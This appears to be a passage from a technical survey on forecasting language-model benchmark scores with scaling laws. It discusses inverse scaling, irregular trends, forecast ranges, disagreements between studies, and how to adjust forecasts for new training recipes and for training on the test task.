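OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report contains a successful long-range forecast and a trend that changed direction. The forecast was for performance on HumanEval at 1,000 times the compute of the largest fitted model. OpenAI limited it to problems that every fitted model could sometimes solve, which removed the problems most likely to jump from no success to some. OpenAI also notes that performance on a single problem may occasionally get worse with scale.

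The reversal came on Hindsight Neglect, a task about judging whether a bet was worth taking. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the prompt first gives examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. The model must then decide whether it was right to take a bet whose outcome does not match the odds, such as a very poor bet that happened to win. The correct answer depends on the expected value, but the examples also fit the simpler rule of judging a bet by its outcome.

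On the Hindsight Neglect task, larger models had scored worse than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. This can happen when the wrong answer is the more probable continuation of the text, because larger models choose it more consistently. A curve fitted to OpenAI's smaller models would have forecast an even lower score for GPT-4, but OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the decline. Researchers call such a fall followed by a rise U-shaped scaling.

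Smaller models could not have revealed this trend, but scale may not be its only cause. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size, data or training method, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the reversal came from other changes.

#### How common irregular trends are

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, tried to find out how often scores follow a regular trend. They took the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used and plotted each model's score against its loss on a general collection of text. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly enough to follow a simple formula closely. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

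- inverse, where the score falls as the loss improves;
- nonmonotonic, where the score changes direction;
- noisy, where the score improves but with a lot of scatter;
- trendless, where the score shows no clear relation to the loss;
- breakthrough, where the score stays flat and then rises sharply.

Not all of these cases are real changes in the trend. A noisy task may only need more questions or more training runs to show its trend. A breakthrough may follow a sigmoid, which is hard to extrapolate from the flat part but easier once the rise has begun. Some trendless tasks may be too hard for every model tested. Inverse and nonmonotonic tasks are the most serious problem, because the usual formulas always rise with scale.

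The 39% figure comes from research models with between about 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Larger models might show a clear trend on tasks where these smaller models were still at the floor, or a reversal on tasks that had looked regular. The study also classifies the shapes of curves and does not measure forecast error. It gives forecasters good reason not to assume a regular trend on an untested benchmark, but it does not mean that 61% of forecasts for large models will fail.

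A task can also be classified differently in different experiments. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre and colleagues' results on ten of the tasks with those from DataDecide, and three tasks showed clearly different trends. CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean scaling law in DataDecide, which gave the models more answer choices. BoolQ showed a trend in Gadre and colleagues' results but looked trendless in DataDecide because the models there covered too narrow a range of losses.

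### Giving a range

A forecast for a much larger model needs a range, and a range that covers only test noise is too narrow. The table gives 95% ranges for the invented family under three formulas, including only the noise from testing the four small models on 500 questions. The direct law is Krajewski and colleagues' formula with two fitted numbers.

| Formula | 50B forecast | 95% range | 500B forecast | 95% range |
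|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ceiling 100% | 60% | 54–65% | 83% | 76–88% |
| Sigmoid, ceiling 80% | 57% | 52–61% | 72% | 68–75% |
| Direct law | 55% | 50–60% | 73% | 67–78% |

The three ranges overlap at 50B, but the two sigmoids' ranges no longer do at 500B. If one ceiling is right, a forecaster who assumed the other will probably report a 95% range that misses the actual score. A simple improvement is to fit every plausible formula and report the full span, which is 50% to 65% at 50B and 67% to 88% at 500B. If there are several training runs at each size, the forecaster can also refit each formula many times, choosing one run per size at random, and add the resulting spread.

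A statistical model of many families can produce a range for each forecast directly. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 95% ranges for scores on Hugging Face's two Open LLM Leaderboards, and nearly all the ranges contained the actual score. Their width came mainly from the scatter of scores around the fitted trend, not from uncertainty about the trend, so adding models would not narrow them much. The test did not include models far larger than any on the leaderboards, for which uncertainty about the trend should matter more.

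None of these ranges allows for a break in the trend beyond the data. Ranges based on the errors of past forecasts partly do, because some of those forecasts may have missed such breaks. If a new forecast is like n earlier ones, the probability that its error is no larger than their largest error is n/(n + 1). This is a simple form of conformal prediction, a method of building ranges from past errors that Bryant and Liu recommend for forecasts of loss.

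Published errors allow a rough version of this calculation for benchmark scores. The largest of Krajewski and colleagues' twelve errors was 5.6 points, at a ratio of up to 6.7, which suggests that a similar forecast has a 12/13 (92%) chance of falling within about 6 points of the actual score. The largest of Bhagia and colleagues' eight errors with the task loss was 10.4 points at a ratio of about 80 and 11.1 points at about 200, which suggests an 8/9 (89%) chance of falling within 10 or 11 points.

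These ranges are probably too narrow. Bhagia and colleagues left two noisy tasks out of their main results, and Krajewski and colleagues dropped scores close to what guessing would produce. The eight errors at each ratio also come from a single target model, so they are not independent. A forecaster can get errors that are more relevant by repeating the forecast within the family, adding one model to the fit at a time. Van Adrichem and colleagues plot the error of each such forecast against the size of the largest model in the fit, which shows how the error depends on the distance to the target.

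The forecaster should then check how often the ranges contain the actual scores. The neural network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* gives ranges meant to contain 80% of later accuracies in a training run, and they contained 77.6%. That is close, but predicting the rest of a run already under way is easier than forecasting a larger model's scores.

### Why studies disagree about reliability

Some studies report errors of one or two points, while others call these forecasts unreliable. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fitted its scaling laws to training runs of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs, then trained a model with eight times the compute of the largest of those runs. The model's loss and its score on CORE, which combines many tasks, both fell on the predicted curves. The table compares this result with others.

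| Study | What it forecast or examined | Extrapolation ratio in compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | Accuracy on 12 benchmarks | Up to 6.7 | Average error 2.0 points |
| *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* | One combined score | 8 | On the predicted curve |
| Gadre and colleagues | Average error rate on 17 tasks | More than 20 | Within 0.05% of its value |
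| Xu and colleagues | Accuracy on 8 benchmarks | 27 | Average error about 1.5 points |
| Bhagia and colleagues | Accuracy on 8 tasks | About 80 | Average error 3.8 points, largest 10.4 |
| OpenAI | Average log pass rate on chosen problems | At least 1,000 | Close in five of six groups |
| Lourie, Hu and Cho | Shape of the trend on 46 tasks | No forecast | 18 tasks regular |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed Gadre and colleagues' results, and their 39% figure counts all 46 tasks in that study, while the average that Gadre and colleagues forecast accurately covers only 17. Krajewski and colleagues also exclude near-chance scores, which removes many of the cases that Lourie, Hu and Cho would call trendless.

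Averaging across tasks also hides errors in the individual forecasts. If the forecasts for 17 tasks had independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the error in their average would have a standard deviation of only 1.2 points. A developer can therefore rely on the average to judge whether a model is better overall, but not to predict its score on a particular test.

The metric matters too. OpenAI's forecast reached much further than the others, but it was for the logarithm of a pass rate, which changes smoothly where accuracy may not. Multiple-choice accuracy is harder because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, the problem described in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*

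The extrapolation ratio probably explains some of the remaining variation in error. Among the forecasts of accuracy on individual benchmarks, the largest errors in the table are at the largest ratio. But the studies also used different methods and benchmarks, so the table cannot show how much of the increase in error is due to the ratio. Xu and colleagues' low error at a ratio of 27 depended on results from another large model.

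These differences do not fully resolve the disagreement, because a forecaster still has to decide whether to trust a regular trend on a new benchmark. Lourie, Hu and Cho advise checking for a regular trend in each new setting, and the successful studies support this advice. Bhagia and colleagues made two forecasts of the 7B model's ARC-Challenge score from the same small models at the same extrapolation ratio, changing only which loss they used. The errors were 10.4 and 0.9 points.

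## Carrying a forecast to a new generation or training recipe

A developer planning the largest model of a new series often has scores from only one or two small models in it, but a full set from the previous series. A curve of score against compute fitted to the previous series usually won't fit the new one, because developers change the training recipe between generations to get more out of their compute.

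Plotting scores against training compute accounts for some of these changes. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, about 29 per parameter, and Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion, almost 1,900 per parameter. That comes to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOPs for the older model and 7.2 × 10²³ for the newer one. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) found that the two performed about equally well. A curve of Llama 2 scores against parameter count would have badly underestimated the 8B model, while a curve against compute would have been close. Compute may not always work this well, since Krajewski and colleagues had to extend their accuracy law when the ratio of tokens to parameters varied.

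Better text, distillation and post-training can also raise scores with little or no change in pre-training compute. How a model is used matters too, as Qwen3's AIME scores with and without long reasoning showed. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, let models look up passages from standard training datasets while answering. On MMLU, this helped about as much as using five times the pre-training compute. With extra computation to process the passages, Llama 3.1 8B gained 10 points without further training.

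When a model works as an agent, taking many steps to complete a task, its score also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its attempts. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with the paper's simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold using the same model reached 62.2%. If an old series was tested with one scaffold and a new series with the other, a forecaster could mistake this difference for progress between generations.

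### Shifts and changes of slope

The logit of the sigmoid is z = k × log₁₀ C + m, where C is training compute. If a new recipe makes every model perform as if it had M times as much training compute, z rises by k × log₁₀ M at every size, so the curve shifts but keeps the same slope. M is called a compute multiplier. One small model from the new series is enough to estimate it, as long as that model scores above the floor and uses the same recipe as the planned large model.

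The multiplier can vary widely between benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tested a method that selects pre-training text for its similarity to a set of benchmarks. The method's multiplier over unfiltered text averaged 4.7, but it was 10.4 on ARC-Easy, 9.5 on PIQA, 2.8 on WebQuestions (short factual questions) and 1.8 on WinoGrande. If the old recipe scores 50% on a benchmark and k is 1.19, a multiplier of 10.4 raises the score to 77%, while one of 1.8 raises it to 58%. The forecaster therefore has to estimate the shift separately for each benchmark.

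If the new recipe helps some sizes more than others, the slope changes as well, and results from one small model are not enough to detect this. This can happen when a developer starts distilling only its small models.

### How stable the best scores were over time

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a curve fitted to models from one period still described those from the next. They took thousands of post-trained models from the second Open LLM Leaderboard and plotted each score against the pre-training compute of the underlying base model. They then estimated the 98th percentile, the score that only 2% of models with a given amount of compute exceed, as a sigmoid:

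q(C) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + β log₁₀ C)).

Here y₀ is the floor, L is the height of the curve, and a and β set its position and slope. The fit minimises a slightly smoothed pinball loss, which counts each point by which a model's score exceeds the curve as 0.98 and each point by which it falls short as 0.02, so the curve lies near the top of the scores.

The highest score at each level of compute would be a less reliable target, because a single odd model can determine it. One model built on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH, while the next best model with the same base scored 36%. The highest score also tends to rise because people test more models.

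The researchers divided the models into four periods, the first running up to June 2024 and the other three covering one quarter each through March 2025. They fitted a curve to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next. The table also shows the 98th-percentile score at 10²⁴ FLOPs, from a fit to all periods together, and how much post-training improved on the base models.

| Benchmark | Score at 10²⁴ FLOPs | Result in the next period | Gain from post-training |
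|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3% | Stable | Small |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | Stable | Small |
| BBH | 70.0% | Stable | Small |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning about stories) | 53.5% | Stable | Small |
| IFEval | 82.8% | Curve too low at first | Large |
| MATH, hardest problems | 53.9% | Curve too low, most clearly at first | Large |

"Stable" means that the share of new models at or below the old curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This is a loose standard, because a curve can pass even if twice as many models beat it as intended (4% instead of 2%). A curve that is far too high would also pass, since the share cannot exceed 100%. The pinball loss does penalise such a curve, and it also stayed steady on these four benchmarks.

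The researchers tested each curve only at levels of compute that both periods covered, so their results show how scores changed over time at a given compute and provide no evidence about extrapolation to larger models. Llama 3 8B was the base of 167 models in the first period and 197 of the models from early 2025. Much of the test therefore concerns new post-training of old base models, which is an easier case than a new generation.

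Zhang and colleagues later evaluated about 2,400 more open models released between April 2024 and March 2026, including some from new generations such as the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 series. The old curves remained a good upper limit on most benchmarks. The main exception was again hard mathematics, where the best scores rose mostly among models with the most compute and hardly at all among those with less. This looks like a change of slope, so a forecaster who tested only a small model from a new series might have concluded that nothing had changed.

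Post-training can also change the slope. On MuSR, larger models had a clear advantage over smaller ones only after post-training. A forecaster who takes the slope from base models could therefore underestimate how much post-trained models gain from increased size.

The choice of horizontal axis affects how large the change between generations appears. In a separate analysis by parameter count, the estimated 98th-percentile score of a 13-billion-parameter model on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. Some of this rise comes from longer training. For instance, training Qwen3 14B took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, more than three times as many as Llama 2 70B. On MMLU-Pro the same estimate rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage.

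Base models trained with more compute quite often scored below those trained with less. Most of these comparisons are between families, so they show that a difference in recipe can outweigh a difference in compute, not that size fails to help within a family. The top scores of post-trained models rose much more consistently with compute, partly because a high percentile over many models is less affected by the peculiarities of any one of them.

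### Training on the test task

Part of the shift between generations comes from developers preparing their models for the kinds of question found in benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task. It includes adding question-and-answer examples to the pre-training data, or choosing the data by how much it improves benchmark scores. The training data doesn't have to include the actual test questions.

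The researchers compared base models trained before November 2023 with those trained after, because developers' technical reports began to mention such practices around then. The 56 models had 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The gap shrank to half a point on each benchmark, a difference that was not statistically significant.

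Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, fine-tuning only the older models gave them an advantage of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K over versions that were not fine-tuned, slightly more than the original gaps. The second changed the format of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. The newer models led by 12 and 11 points when asked to pick from a list of options, but had no significant advantage when each possible answer was scored as a continuation of the text. Memorised test questions would not easily explain such a large effect of format. The newer models seem to have become better at multiple-choice tests without necessarily knowing more.

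A forecaster cannot correct for this by adding a fixed number of points. Before fine-tuning, the older models began to rise above chance on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they did so at 5.6 × 10²⁰, about 23 times less. A model between these two levels therefore scores above chance only after fine-tuning, while a much smaller one stays at chance even then.

A better correction is to fine-tune the small models of both series on the same task data before comparing them. This also made the trend more regular. A straight line in log compute accounted for 63% of the variation in the older models' MMLU scores before fine-tuning and 95% after. But a curve fitted to the fine-tuned scores forecasts the large model's score after the same fine-tuning, which may differ from the score its developer publishes.

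A later study, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), reports that fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 27 points higher on average than the base models. When the researchers first adapted all the models to the test task with reinforcement learning, the gap almost disappeared. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, kept a consistent advantage. Task preparation therefore explains a large part of the gains from post-training, but some recipes seem to add ability beyond it.

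The same caution applies to progress between generations. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the adjustment reduced the improvement in the best scores at a given compute to about a sixth of its original size. Their main comparison covers base models from before long reasoning became common, so it doesn't show how much of the more recent progress in mathematics has the same cause.

### Changed pre-training data

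When a new series differs mainly in its training text, a forecaster may be able to translate the old series' scaling law. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, developed a method for doing this with loss. They trained 88 models on each of six datasets, ranging from general web text to pure code, and paired models that had the same number of parameters and tokens. The losses in each pair followed

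L₁ − E₁ ≈ K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ,

where L₀ and L₁ are the losses on the old and new datasets, and E₀ and E₁ are the corresponding irreducible losses. On logarithmic axes, K shifts the line and κ changes its slope. Across pairs of datasets, K ranged from 0.55 to 1.72 and κ from 0.88 to 1.13. Most of the difference was therefore a shift, but the researchers found that ignoring κ made extrapolation substantially worse.

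The translated laws remained accurate for models trained with 10²¹ FLOPs, 20 times the largest budget in the fit. With as few as eight models trained on the new dataset, translation could give a better scaling law than fitting those eight alone. All the models used the same training code and broadly the same settings, so the experiment does not cover a generation that also changes architecture or post-training.

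*InfoLaw* (2026) goes further by including text quality and repetition in the law itself. The researchers fitted it to models with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the loss for mixtures outside the fit, whereas an ordinary scaling law needs new training runs for each mixture. The mixtures used text the researchers had already graded for quality, so a developer with an entirely new source of data would still have to grade it and check the forecast.

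Neither method forecasts benchmark accuracy, and the relation between loss and benchmark results also depends on the data. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to compare loss on general text with loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. They changed one part of the recipe at a time. Model size, context length and optimiser settings had little or no effect on the relation, and the tokenizer usually had only a minor effect. Replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, also made little difference. Changing the pre-training data shifted the relation substantially, and removing duplicates from a dataset shifted it slightly.

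Models with the same loss can therefore be expected to do equally well on a benchmark only if they were trained on the same data. Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity-capability correspondence and rely on it when comparing architectures on fixed data. The supporting evidence, however, is about loss on the benchmark's correct answers. Equal accuracy is a stronger claim, and Xu and colleagues' GSM8K results are evidence against it.

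This is a serious problem for two-step forecasts. Suppose the old series reached 60% on a benchmark at a loss of 2.0. If the new series is trained on more mathematics or code, it may get a quite different score at the same loss, so the forecast can be wrong even if the forecaster predicts the loss perfectly. The forecaster has to refit the second step, from loss to accuracy, using checkpoints of the new small models that score above the floor.

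### Release dates and early scores

Without a curve for the new series, a forecaster can estimate progress from release dates. Pimpale and colleagues tested this on 38 models from the second Open LLM Leaderboard. They sorted the models by date into four groups, then forecast each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. They counted errors only for the models that were the best of their time.

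The most accurate method predicted Ruan and colleagues' general capability measure from a model's release date, then converted that measure into a benchmark score. Its root-mean-square error was 8.2 points, compared with 10.5 when it used compute instead of release date. Release date probably does better because it reflects improvements in training recipes as well as growth in compute. But when the researchers forecast scores directly, without the capability measure, release date did slightly worse than compute (12.5 points against 11.9). These differences are uncertain because few models were the best of their time.

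A trend in the best models' scores over time gives the same forecast for a developer's 8B and 70B models if both come out on the same day. It is more useful as a check on the old curve. If the curve forecasts a score far below the trend, the new recipe may have made the curve obsolete.

Once the new model exists, a few of its own scores help much more. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress, their method for filling in missing benchmark scores, on 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. They predicted each model's scores using only those of earlier models, plus 1, 5 or 10 of its own. The median error was 9.2 points with one score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

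Some of that improvement comes from counting the scores given to the method as errors of zero. If a model has 30 known scores and the method is given ten, a third of the errors are automatically zero. The median of all 30 errors is then at about the 25th percentile of the errors on the 20 actual predictions. The typical error on an unmeasured benchmark is therefore larger than 2.6 points.

Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, recommends first running the benchmarks that best predict the others, and found that this approach remained among the best for models released later. Smola also warns that too few models in the BenchPress data have scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations between benchmarks well.

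Before the large model exists, a developer could still use BenchPress to fill in missing scores for the new series' small models, then estimate from those scores how far each benchmark's curve has shifted. Errors in the filled-in scores would carry over into the forecast, so running the most important benchmarks is safer than predicting their scores.

### Testing whether the old curve still applies

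A forecaster can reuse the old slope provisionally and test it before relying on it.

1. Fit the old series against training compute, and record how large its forecast errors were at different extrapolation ratios.
2. Test the smallest comparable models of the new series. Rerun the old models if the prompts, tools or reasoning settings have changed.
3. Keep the old slope and refit only the intercept, separately for each benchmark.
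4. Forecast the score of a middle-sized model in the new series, then test that model.
5. If the error is larger than the old series' errors at a similar ratio, withdraw the forecast for the large model. Otherwise, refit the intercept with the middle model included and make the final forecast.

The invented family from the section on fitting curves can serve as the old series. Its slope is 1.19 with a ceiling of 100%, and its 0.5B and 1.6B models scored 12% and 20%. Suppose the new series' models of the same sizes score 20% and 31%, and every new model trains on the same number of tokens. At both sizes, the logit is about 0.6 higher than in the old series, which is equivalent to roughly three times as much compute. The old slope then gives forecasts of 60% for a new 16B model and 73% for a new 50B model.

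Suppose the old series' forecasts were off by at most 5 points at a ratio of about ten. If the new 16B model scores 58%, the old slope passes the test. If it scores 51%, the error is 9 points and the forecaster should withdraw the 73% forecast. The slope from the small models to the 16B model is then only about 0.83, which would give a forecast of 61% for the 50B model. That forecast depends heavily on one middle-sized model, so the developer should train another size before relying on it.

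The two smallest models are too close in size to reveal this problem reliably. The 16B model is a better test, but the slope could still change between 16B and 50B. This is a particular concern for hard mathematics, where the models with the most compute made most of the recent gains. For such a benchmark, the middle model should be as close to the target's size as the budget allows.
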